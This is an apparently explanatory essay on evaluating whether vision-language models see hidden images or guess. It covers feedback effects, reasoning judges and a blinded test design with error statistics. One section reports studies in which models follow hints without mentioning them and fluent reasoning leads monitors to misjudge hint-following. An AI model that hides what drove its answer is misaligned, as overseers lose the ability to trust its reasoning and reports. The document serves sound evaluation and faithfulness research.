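Suppose there are ten equally likely names, and the tester and the model rank them by fame in the same order. If the tester says after every wrong guess whether the right person is more or less famous, the model can start near the middle and rule out part of the list each time. Three tries are then enough to find any of seven names: one on the first try, two more on the second and four more on the third. The chance of success is 70%, compared with 30% when the tester only says "no", even though the model sees the picture no better.

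Explanations can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues selected visual mathematics problems that a model had got wrong and GPT-4o had got right. They told the model its answer was wrong, either with or without an explanation from GPT-4o. LLaVA-OneVision-7B corrected 18.0% of its errors without the explanation and 36.2% with it. But more detail doesn't always help. Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 72.2% of its errors without the explanation and 66.8% with it.

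In another part of the study, a person gave several leading models increasingly detailed feedback on 120 tasks, mostly visual puzzles. The third message stated the correct answer, because most questions had four options and Zhao and colleagues were concerned that models would reach it by elimination. OpenAI's o1 corrected 39.1% of its errors after the first message, 18.8% after the second and the remaining 42.2% after the third. Counting all three rounds as self-correction would credit o1 with fixing every error, including those it fixed only after being told the answer.

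### The Mona Lisa on the third attempt

We can apply this arithmetic to the informal Mona Lisa test. According to the AI Frontier Lectures summary, ChatGPT could outline the face but named the wrong person, and Qwen3 noticed a profile but couldn't name anyone. So it is reasonable to ask how often a model that sees only a face would answer "Mona Lisa" by its third try.

The answer depends on which names the model chooses from. The table shows the chances for four lists of equally likely names and for a list of 15 in which the Mona Lisa has a 30% chance and each other name has a 5% chance. The elimination columns assume that the tester rejects each wrong name and that the model doesn't repeat it.

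| Names considered | Right within three fresh trials | Right within three tries, with elimination | Wrong twice, then right, with elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, equally likely | 48.8% | 60% | 20% |
| 10, equally likely | 27.1% | 30% | 10% |
| 20, equally likely | 14.3% | 15% | 5% |
| 50, equally likely | 5.9% | 6% | 2% |
| 15, Mona Lisa favoured | 65.7% | 68.1% | 16.0% |

The chance of success by the third try ranges from 6% to 68%, depending mostly on the assumed list. It is unclear from the summary whether the attempts took place in one conversation, but this makes little difference except with the shortest list. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, because the Mona Lisa is an obvious candidate for a hidden portrait.

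GPT-4o gave two wrong answers and then a right one. A model that recognised the face on half of its attempts, and named someone else on the others, would produce that sequence 12.5% of the time. A model that guessed from ten equally likely names would do so 10% of the time, and one whose guesses favoured the Mona Lisa 16% of the time. These probabilities are similar, so the three answers alone don't establish whether GPT-4o recognised the face or guessed, though the summary's verdict of a lucky guess is plausible.

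### When a second look is real perception

A right answer after feedback can still come from the picture, with the feedback only prompting the model to look again. If the model has image tools, "try again" may lead it to shrink the picture, which can make a hidden word readable, or to enlarge a different part of it.

This explanation is easiest to defend when there are many possible answers. On a dot plate with 90 possible two-digit numbers, ruling out one wrong number only raises the chance of a lucky guess from 1.11% to 1.12%. If a model then reads a large share of the plates correctly, elimination can't be the reason.

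A model without tools receives the same image patches on the second attempt, but it may use them differently, since it can now compare the image with its first answer and detect a detail that doesn't fit. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of medical models, offers some indirect support. It sent models three increasingly strong corrective messages and separated corrections made before the model received the answer from those made after. Models that were more accurate to begin with, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corrected more errors without being given the answer. Greater knowledge may have helped them re-examine the image, but it may also have made the right answer their second choice from the start.

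Redrawing did sometimes help in the box-drawing experiment. On the hardest fifth of the pictures, it produced a better box 39% of the time after the initial training. But on the easy pictures it made the box worse 63% of the time, and the model couldn't reliably tell whether a new box was better or worse. Even when Tripathy and Krishnan drew the correct box on the picture, the model's next attempt hardly improved, so looking at an image again doesn't guarantee that a model uses what the image shows.

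### Separating a better look from helpful feedback

A tester can check whether the feedback helped by giving the model the same number of tries in fresh conversations, without feedback. If the model does just as well, the feedback gave no benefit beyond the extra attempts. If it does better with feedback, it may have ruled out wrong answers, read the picture more accurately, or both.

A tester can help separate these causes by following every answer, right or wrong, with a neutral request to look again. The tester has to use the same wording each time and count the final answer, even if the first was better. The second look is useful if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Tran tried something similar, asking the text model to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. The model corrected none of its 81 errors and changed five right answers to wrong ones.

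*Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2024) asks a model to review its answer and counts any change as a judgement that the first answer was wrong. A model that changes wrong answers much more often than right ones has some ability to recognise its errors. If it changes both equally often, the request has only made its answers less consistent.

The tester can also run the whole conversation without the image, rejecting wrong answers and stopping at right ones as before. Suppose a model is right by the third try 60% of the time with the images and 45% of the time without them. The correction for guessing gives (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 27%. A guess rate measured on a single try would not account for the help from feedback.

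A run without images doesn't detect a model that sees a vague face and then guesses famous names, just as it doesn't detect one that guesses a word after reading part of it. Testing the model on hidden portraits of less famous people, with the same feedback, would expose this guessing, because the model would use up its three tries on people like Einstein and Napoleon.

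## What the model's written reasoning can and cannot show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one way to tell perception from luck is to read it. A model that writes "the dark roofs form a brow and the snow below them a nose" seems to have seen the hidden face, while one that writes "hidden portraits usually show the Mona Lisa" was probably guessing. A tester could therefore count a right answer only if the reasoning that led to it is sound. Researchers have tried this rule in mathematics, but it is hard to apply.

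### Counting only answers with approved reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@k. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second model, the judge, reads each solution that reached the right answer and decides whether its reasoning is accurate and complete. The ordinary pass@k estimator uses *c*, the number of right answers in *n* attempts. CoT-Pass@k replaces *c* with *d*, the number of attempts that are right and also have the judge's approval:

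CoT-Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose a model is right in three of five attempts, but the judge approves only one of the three correct solutions. Pass@3 is 100%, but CoT-Pass@3 is 60% because four of the ten possible sets of three attempts leave out the approved solution.

Wen and colleagues used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version that had received further training on mathematics problems. With many tries, the original model caught up with the trained one on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k on two sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 tries. A small model with eight billion parameters judged each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

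### How well the judges notice errors

The measure's reliability depends on how accurately the judge assesses the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested judges on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They kept each original solution and made four altered versions, each with a different kind of planted error. Three judge models each assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows how often each judge accepted each version. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

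| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| False number in the middle, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning missing, right answer | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The judges accepted solutions with a false number in an intermediate step about as often as solutions without one. This matters most for CoT-Pass@k, where the judge checks only solutions with correct answers.

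The last two rows suggest that both judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, mainly check whether a solution's final answer agrees with the reasoning before it. They usually rejected solutions whose final answer didn't match the reasoning. They accepted more solutions when the wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though those solutions contained more errors.

A single altered number is a mild error, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on it. The judges also don't approve everything, since Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the correct solutions by older models and 94.8% of those by newer ones. With 64 tries, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones. The smaller gap may mean that the newer models reason better, but it is weak evidence because the judges miss so many planted errors.

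All this evidence comes from mathematics, where the written solution contains most of what a judge needs. But to check a description of a hidden face, the judge has to see the face, and most models can't find the hidden content themselves. The tester could help by giving the judge the control image, the plain drawing of the hidden shape.

The judge would also have to reject a false description that ends in the right answer. A tester can check this by planting errors, such as changing "the face looks left" to "the face looks right" while keeping the answer. If the judge approves both versions equally often, its approval is not evidence that the description is true.

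Even a perfect judge would only establish that the written reasoning was correct. The reasoning might still leave out what actually produced the answer.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning. The researchers added hints to text-only multiple-choice questions and checked the reasoning when a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

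Young ran a similar experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

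DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this experiment, nearly double Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The overall rate also depends heavily on the scoring method, rising from 69.7% to 82.6% when Young applied a second automatic method to the same cases. None of these figures therefore measures how often models in general hide their use of hints.

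Some models write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. A tester who reads only the answer will miss many acknowledgements. In a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise reports that 55.4% of cases contained an acknowledgement only in the thinking text.

#### Hints in pictures

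Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended these experiments to multimodal models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. Every question came in two versions, one with a hint towards the right answer and one with a hint towards the wrong one. Some hints were in the text, such as a suggested answer or asterisks around an option. Others were in the picture, such as a suggested answer written on it or a thicker box around one object.

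Models mentioned hints in the picture less often than similar hints in the text, and almost never mentioned the thicker box. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a hint when it sounds like a reasonable basis for an answer, as a suggested answer does but the thickness of a line doesn't. The researchers could see some commercial models' reasoning only indirectly, so they may have missed some mentions.

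Reasoning models also mentioned hints less often when the hint pointed to the right answer. This case matters more for illusion tests, where the concern is that hints raise the score. Young cites a larger difference in a study by Cornish and Rogers, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colours of polygons in pictures that also contained marks indicating one of the answer options. When the marks indicated the right option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 50 to 91 out of 100. A circle around a hidden face could raise a model's score on an illusion image in the same way.

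The researchers then took 50 pictures that the model had answered correctly without help and added marks indicating that a wrong option was correct. In a second version, they also added a text hint for the same wrong option.

| Misleading hints | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

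With the text hint, the model explained itself more openly but answered less accurately. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had explanations that mentioned only the text. A reader of those explanations would have had no reason to suspect the marks, which had been enough to mislead the model in 44 of the pictures.

Small tests of newer models also show that a model can follow a hint without mentioning it, or mention one without following it. When given misleading marks and text together, GPT-6 Luna followed the hints on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity but never mentioned them. On 49 questions about recoloured photographs, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned the hints 40 times but followed them only twice.

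Asking a model to be open about hints doesn't stop it from following them. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to present its visual evidence first and acknowledge any hints. On 40 polygon pictures, the number of unacknowledged wrong answers fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the hints on 39 of them.

If the model's written reasoning mentions a hint, a tester has reason to examine the answer more closely, but the model may also have used a hint without mentioning it.

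#### Why fluent reasoning can mislead a reader

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning if its answer came from the picture. They used mathematics problems contained entirely in a picture and added a misleading hint as text. A second model, the monitor, then read the reasoning. In one version of the task, the monitor was told that there might have been a hint and had to decide whether the hint had influenced the first model. In the other, it was not told about hints and had to decide whether the first model had relied mainly on text or on the picture.

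For models trained to reason at length, the monitor generally did better when it was told about the hint. Otherwise, it often misclassified hint-following as visual reasoning, because the models had worked the hint into a long, coherent argument. For models without this training, the monitor did better on the general question, because their shorter reasoning was visibly inconsistent with the picture. A tester looking for an accidental hint usually has the harder task, because they don't know what to look for.

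Hints written in the picture mostly influenced answers about as much as hints in the text, and their influence was about as easy to detect. Balasubramanian and colleagues, however, found that models mention image hints less often than text hints. The two studies used different models and measures, and a monitor can sometimes detect a hint's influence even if the model doesn't mention the hint.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tracked how likely 18 models were to give each answer as their reasoning progressed. The models often favoured their final answer before they began to reason or within the first few steps, and the later steps mostly reinforced it. Much of a long description may therefore come after the answer is effectively settled.

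The written reasoning can still affect the answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement into the models' reasoning on questions they could otherwise answer. Accuracy dropped sharply, whereas with a neutral sentence in the same position it averaged 93.6% to 96.0%. If a model writes early on that a hidden face has a beard, that sentence may influence its answer more than the picture does.

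### Measuring how much a trace adds

A statement in a reasoning trace is evidence of perception only if the model makes it more often when it has seen the hidden content than when it has guessed. Suppose half of a model's right answers about hidden faces come from perception and half from guessing. The model names the correct quarter of the picture 80% of the time when it has seen the face and 25% of the time when it has guessed. If it names the correct quarter, the probability that it saw the face rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.25), or 76%. If it writes "I can see a face" equally often in both cases, that sentence leaves the probability at 50%.

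By this standard, the best evidence is a specific detail that the tester can check against the picture. A record of tool operations is weaker, and a general claim to have looked at the picture is weaker still.

#### Asking for a location

The simplest detail to check is where the hidden thing is. After recording the model's answer, the tester can ask the model to draw a box around whatever it named. The wording should be the same for every picture and answer. "Where is the face?" would be a leading question, and asking for a location before the model has answered would imply that something is hidden.

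For generated images, the control image gives the true location. *Chain of Evidence* (2026), which tests whether models can point to the evidence for their answers in documents, offers a possible scoring rule. A box counts as correct if its centre falls inside the true region or if the overlap is at least 0.3. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

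This rule is too easy to satisfy for many hidden-content images, because the hidden shape is often large and central. If the shape covers a third of the picture, a box around the whole picture has an overlap of 0.33 and passes. A box in the middle also passes whenever the middle belongs to the shape. The tester can prevent this by using smaller shapes, placing them equally often in each quarter of the picture, and requiring more overlap. Running the test without pictures then gives the guess rate for locations, as it does for answers.

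The tester should report the location score separately from the answer score, because a model can get the answer right and the location wrong, or the reverse. In *VISTAQA* (2026), several models correctly said that some stained-glass windows were circular but marked irrelevant parts of the picture. Others accurately marked a blue vehicle but misstated its position relative to a truck. A wrong location doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it may be bad at drawing boxes. The tester can measure that ability by asking the model to locate plainly visible objects.

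A model that correctly locates a hidden figure has detected something, but it may still have guessed what the figure is. In the Mona Lisa test, ChatGPT reportedly outlined the face and then named the wrong person. To test recognition, the tester needs a detail that differs among the likely answers, such as gaze direction or hair shape. The model could recall such details of a famous picture, so the tester should change them. If the tester mirrors the hidden portrait, a model that sees it should report that the head faces the opposite way from the original.

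Asking for such details directly is better than waiting for the model to mention them. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from the picture in each of about 5,300 test items. They measured how much each removal changed the answer probabilities of eight open models, and whether the models' explanations mentioned the object. These two measures would correlate strongly if models reliably mentioned the objects that most affected their answers.

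When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged only 0.200 on one set of questions and 0.129 on the other. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it was 0.303 and 0.264. The models often left out objects that had clearly affected their answers and mentioned others that had little effect.

#### Checking a record of tool use

A log of image operations is harder to fake than a written description if the log comes from the software that runs the tools. A model without tools can write "I zoomed in" even though it ran no such operation. Such a log shows which processed images the model received, but not whether it used them.

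A model's choice of image operation can also affect its answer. For example, a model that suspects an image contains a cat may enlarge the area where it expects one and then answer "cat", whatever the enlargement shows. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* separates this effect from the effect of the picture the operation returns.

*CodeV* (2025) checks models that search large pictures by cropping them. A judge model decides whether each crop contains the target object, and the score is the share of right answers for which at least one crop contained it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) goes further and examines whether models respond differently to crops that contain the target and crops that miss it.

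Both checks need adapting for hidden-content images, where enlarging a small part usually makes the shape harder to see. The tester can instead show the processed pictures from the log to people who don't know the answer. If they recognise the hidden content more often than in the original, the operation at least made it easier to see. The tester can then check whether the model used the tool's output by replacing it with output from a different picture.

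In the Mona Lisa test, o3-pro's log would probably pass the first check. But without the replacement test, we can't rule out that o3-pro would have answered "Mona Lisa" whatever the tools returned.

#### Testing a general account of looking

A statement such as "When I squint, a woman's face emerges" is the least useful evidence of perception, because models write convincing descriptions even of pictures they never received. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between those descriptions and descriptions of real pictures.

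A tester can measure how well readers can tell from a model's written reasoning whether it saw the picture or guessed. The tester collects reasoning from runs with and without the picture, keeps only cases where the model gave the same right answer, and asks readers to sort them without knowing which is which. If there are equal numbers of each and the readers are right only half the time, the reasoning gives them no way to tell seeing from guessing. If they do better, the tester can look for the clue they used and check whether it also works on new pictures.

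## A test procedure that separates seeing from guessing

A model's written reasoning can't prove how it reached a right answer, so the test must be designed to rule out explanations other than seeing. Psychologists faced a similar problem with a horse more than a century ago.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out each answer with a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained how he did it. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number on a card, but only 8% of the time when nobody present had seen the card. Wearing large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Questioners were unknowingly jerking their heads up slightly when the tapping reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this.

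Pfungst alternated between trials with and without a questioner who knew the answer, so tiredness couldn't explain Hans's failures. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders was an unreliable control. In 39 of 108 trials, it was unclear whether Hans could see past the edge, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have wrongly concluded that he didn't need to see the questioner.

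The comparison between Hans and a model holds only in part. A model that receives typed text and a picture can't watch the tester's face, so a program that sends fixed prompts blocks this kind of cue completely. But a questioner who doesn't know the answer can still send a prompt that gives it away, and the model may have learned the solution to a famous picture in training. Hans also got his cue while he was still tapping, which is closer to a model trying again after being told "no" than to a model answering a single question.

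Unintended cues remain a problem in animal research. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains of studies in which one experimenter prepares each trial, presents it, watches the animal and records its response. Someone who tests a chatbot by hand usually does all four jobs too.

### Making the pictures

To measure how well a model sees hidden objects, a tester could generate 50 scenes in three versions each: one hides an object, one hides a different object and one hides nothing. This gives 150 pictures and 100 different hidden objects. A test of geometric illusions can follow the same plan, with equal figures in one version and unequal figures in another. The tester can make new versions of a classic illusion by varying features that don't affect the answer, as Sun and colleagues did with the colours in size illusions.

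New pictures with new content rule out answering from memory. Because the paired versions show the same scene with two different right answers, they also rule out answering from the scene alone, such as guessing a horse from a farmyard. Testers should assign objects to scenes at random.

With 100 different objects, a model that always named the same one would be right about only one picture. (Hans often answered "three", so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct three.) Several objects should have similar outlines, so that a vague impression isn't enough to pick the right one. The empty scenes show whether the model reports hidden objects even when there are none.

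A low score might only mean that the pictures are unreadable, so people who don't know the answers should try them first. Pu and colleagues kept 576 of their 960 candidate pictures of hidden animals after screening them by hand. A low score might also mean that the model can't name the objects even when they are plain to see. Showing it the original drawings, without the scenes, tests for that.

### Fixing the prompt and the accepted answers

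The tester then writes one blinded prompt, meaning that neither its wording nor any follow-up depends on the right answer. One example is "Does this picture hide a large object? If so, name it. If not, answer 'none'." The tester uses the same prompt for every picture, including the empty scenes, so they can't unconsciously give hints by adjusting it to the picture.

The tester also lists the accepted answers for each picture before the test, including synonyms and any broader categories that will count. Otherwise, a tester who hopes for success might accept "some kind of animal" for a fox. Pu and colleagues fixed their lists before seeing the models' answers. Such a list can miss a valid synonym, so it helps to try the prompt on a few practice pictures first and leave those pictures out of the results.

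If the prompt lists answer options, the test should also vary their order. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a test of Polish language and culture, rotates the options so that each one appears in every position. A model gets credit only if it picks the right answer every time, so one that always chose the third option would score zero.

### Running the trials

A program sends each picture and prompt in a new conversation and records the answer without responding, so the model can't get help from earlier answers or feedback. Each picture gets five trials, with all the pictures and conditions in random order. If the provider changes the model during the test, the change will then affect every condition about equally.

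Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers more stable, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to a question. At a temperature of zero, it will answer "yes" nearly every time, so the tester can't tell from its answers that the preference is slight.

The tester should also run the basic condition twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a check, comparing two samples from the same model. If the two runs differ by much more than chance allows, something other than the test conditions is affecting the answers.

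### Adding controls and hints

Each further condition changes one thing and runs in its own fresh conversations.

| Condition | What the model receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The same prompt without a picture | The words gave the answer away |
| Empty scene | The scene with nothing hidden | The scene suggested the answer, or the model always reports something |
| Changed image | The same scene with a different hidden object | The model remembered the picture or gave a fixed answer |
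| Leading question | A question naming the hidden object | The model needs the name to find the object |
| Decoy | A question naming an object that isn't there | The model agrees with whatever the question names |
| Hint about looking | Advice to attend to large shapes | The basic prompt failed to bring out an ability |
| Hint about the answer | The type of object, or a list of options | The hint made guessing easier |

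If a prompt contained two hints, the tester couldn't tell which one had helped. Each prompt with a hint needs its own control run without the image, because the hint can change the guess rate.

With the basic prompt and no image, any object the model names can be right for at most one of the 100 pictures that hide something, so its guess rate on those pictures can't exceed 1%. Since the prompt is the same for every picture, the tester can collect 100 answers without an image and check each one against the whole answer list.

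### Scoring and reporting

Before scoring, the program removes each answer's condition label and shuffles the answers. It then compares each one with the answer list for its picture. A person who doesn't know the condition decides the unclear cases, so they can't be more generous when a right answer would fit the theory.

Many tests use a second AI model as the judge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the judge was Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the 25 models under test. The choice of judge adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for them. A fixed answer list avoids most of the problem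 with judges, but it doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording.

The report should give first-attempt accuracy, pass@5 and all-of-5 side by side, with the same three figures for the no-image control. A reader can then see whether a high pass@5 comes from a reliable ability, an occasional success or a high guess rate.

### How many pictures

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing each answer. With 20 unrelated pictures, it would get four right on average. The chance of getting nine or more right is

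P(9 or more) = Σ C(20, *j*) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8²⁰⁻ʲ, for *j* from 9 to 20

which comes to 1.0%. A score of nine is therefore good evidence that the model is doing more than guessing.

Twenty right answers about one picture are much weaker evidence of perception than right answers about 20 different pictures. A model that always gives the same one of five answers has a 20% chance of being right about a randomly chosen picture, and if it is right once, it will be right all 20 times. Across 20 unrelated pictures, it would get about four right.

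*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the particular questions in a test and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating one picture can measure accuracy on that picture very precisely, but it provides almost no information about accuracy on the wider population.

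A test with more pictures can detect a smaller ability. The table gives the lowest score that a guesser with a 20% guess rate would reach at most 1% of the time. The last column gives the 95% interval for a model that gets half the pictures right.

| Unrelated pictures | Right answers needed | As a share | Interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 18 | 36% | 37% to 63% |
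| 100 | 31 | 31% | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 45% to 55% |

Beyond the smallest tests, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many pictures.

### Error bars for small tests

The usual error bar for a share *p* of right answers among *n* pictures is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This works well for thousands of questions but badly for a few dozen. If a model gets none of 20 pictures right, the formula gives an error of zero, as though the model were certain to always fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

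They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For no right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. For nine out of 20, it runs from 26% to 66%. So a score of nine is strong evidence against pure guessing at 20%, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the model would be right about other pictures.

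#### Why repeated trials belong together

Suppose a model answers 10 times about each of 20 pictures, and is always right about nine of them and always wrong about the other 11. That makes 90 right answers out of 200. Treating these as 200 independent results gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. But the nine repeat answers about each picture add no information about how the model would do on new pictures, so the correct standard error is that of 20 results, about 11 points.

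To avoid this mistake, the tester averages the trials for each picture and calculates the error bar from those averages. Related pictures should also be grouped. In the 50-scene test, the two versions that hide something share a scene, so each scene should form one group. Liu and colleagues also grouped related pictures in their ControlTrace study. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of hidden targets, keeping all the scenes for a target together each time. Their 3,000 outline pictures contained only 50 different outlines, so treating every picture as independent could have made the results look much more certain than they were.

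Repeated trials still help by averaging out some of the randomness in the model's answers. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Four trials per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of trials can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In that case, four trials on each of 50 pictures are only as precise as one trial on each of 100 pictures, although they take twice as many conversations. Adding pictures is therefore usually a more efficient way to measure general accuracy, and the repeats are mainly there to show how consistent the model is.

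### Comparing two conditions on the same pictures

When a tester compares two prompts, some pictures will be easier than others with both. Comparing the answers picture by picture removes much of this variation in difficulty.

Suppose a model gets 12 of 40 unrelated pictures right with the basic prompt and 20 right with a hint. If the tester treats these as results from two separate sets of pictures, the gain is 20 percentage points with a 95% interval from −1 to 41, so it could be luck. But suppose 10 answers changed from wrong to right with the hint and two changed from right to wrong. If the hint had no effect, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to two would happen only 3.9% of the time. This calculation, called a sign test, works for small samples.

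With several trials per picture, the tester subtracts one average from the other for each picture and calculates the error bar from these differences. Repeated trials help more here than when measuring a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each get about half the questions right on a 164-question programming test. With one answer per question and no pairing, the difference between the models must be about 11 points to stand out from the noise. Pairing the questions lowers this threshold to eight points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between two and four.

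A tester who compares many hints will sometimes find an apparent improvement by luck. If five independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. Software can do most of the calculations, and *evalci* (2026) describes a free library for paired comparisons and repeated answers.

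### Three invented models

The next example shows how the controls work together. It uses 100 well-known pictures of hidden animals, altered copies that hide a different animal, and 100 new pictures.

The first model sees the hidden animal in 70% of the pictures, always the same ones. The second never sees the animal but takes advantage of hints. The third never sees it either, but remembers the answers to 90% of the well-known pictures. When a prompt lists five animals and a model can't identify the hidden one, it picks from the list at random. When a question names an animal, a model that sees the hidden animal always answers correctly. If it doesn't see the hidden animal, the second model answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the other two do so 10% of the time.

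| Condition | Model that sees | Model that guesses from hints | Model that remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known picture, open question | 70% | 0% | 90% |
| Altered copy, right answer | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered copy, names the original animal | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| New picture, open question | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| New picture, five options | 76% | 20% | 20% |
| No picture, five options | 20% | 20% | 20% |
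| New picture, five options, right at least once in 3 | 85% | 49% | 49% |
| New picture, five options, right every time in 3 | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| New picture, "yes" to the hidden animal | 73% | 90% | 10% |
| New picture, "yes" to a decoy | 3% | 90% | 10% |

Other models outscore the model that sees on the two tests people are most likely to try. The highest score goes to the model that remembers when the pictures are well known, and to the model that guesses from hints when the question names the hidden animal.

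The decoys expose the second model, which says "yes" just as often when the animal isn't there. The third model scores zero on the altered copies. That could mean the copies are hard to see, but the model also names the original animal 90% of the time, which suggests it is relying on memory. The no-image control can't detect this kind of memory.

The model that sees the hidden animal scores about the same on well-known, altered and new pictures. With five answer options it scores 76%, or 70% after the correction for guessing, which matches its score on the open-ended question. It also answers "yes" far more often when asked about the hidden animal than when asked about a decoy.

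Real models will show a mix of these patterns. Suppose a model scores 80% on well-known pictures, 40% on altered copies and 40% on new pictures. If it names the original animal in another 40% of the altered copies, it probably sees some animals and remembers the answers for others. If its wrong answers are scattered among many animals, the altered and new pictures may just be harder.

### Costs and objections

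In the full procedure, the six conditions with pictures require 4,500 conversations per model, with 150 pictures per condition and five trials per picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the models wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question. At that rate, the test would produce about 18 million tokens per model. Running five trials only for the basic prompt and one for each other condition would cut the number of conversations to 1,500.

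Producing good questions can cost more than the computing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* kept only 522 of 3,466 questions after three rounds of review. Generated pictures with known answers need less checking, but people still have to confirm that the hidden content is visible.

#### A strict prompt may understate ability

A model might do badly because the prompt confuses it or makes it too cautious. For example, the option to answer "none" can discourage correct answers. Results from the basic prompt alone can't rule this out, so the procedure adds hints in separate trials. If a hint about how to look raises accuracy on both versions of a scene without causing more false alarms on the empty one, the model had an ability that the basic prompt didn't reveal. Repeating the main comparison with two or three other blinded prompts would show how much the result depends on the wording of one prompt.

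#### New pictures may be unlike real ones

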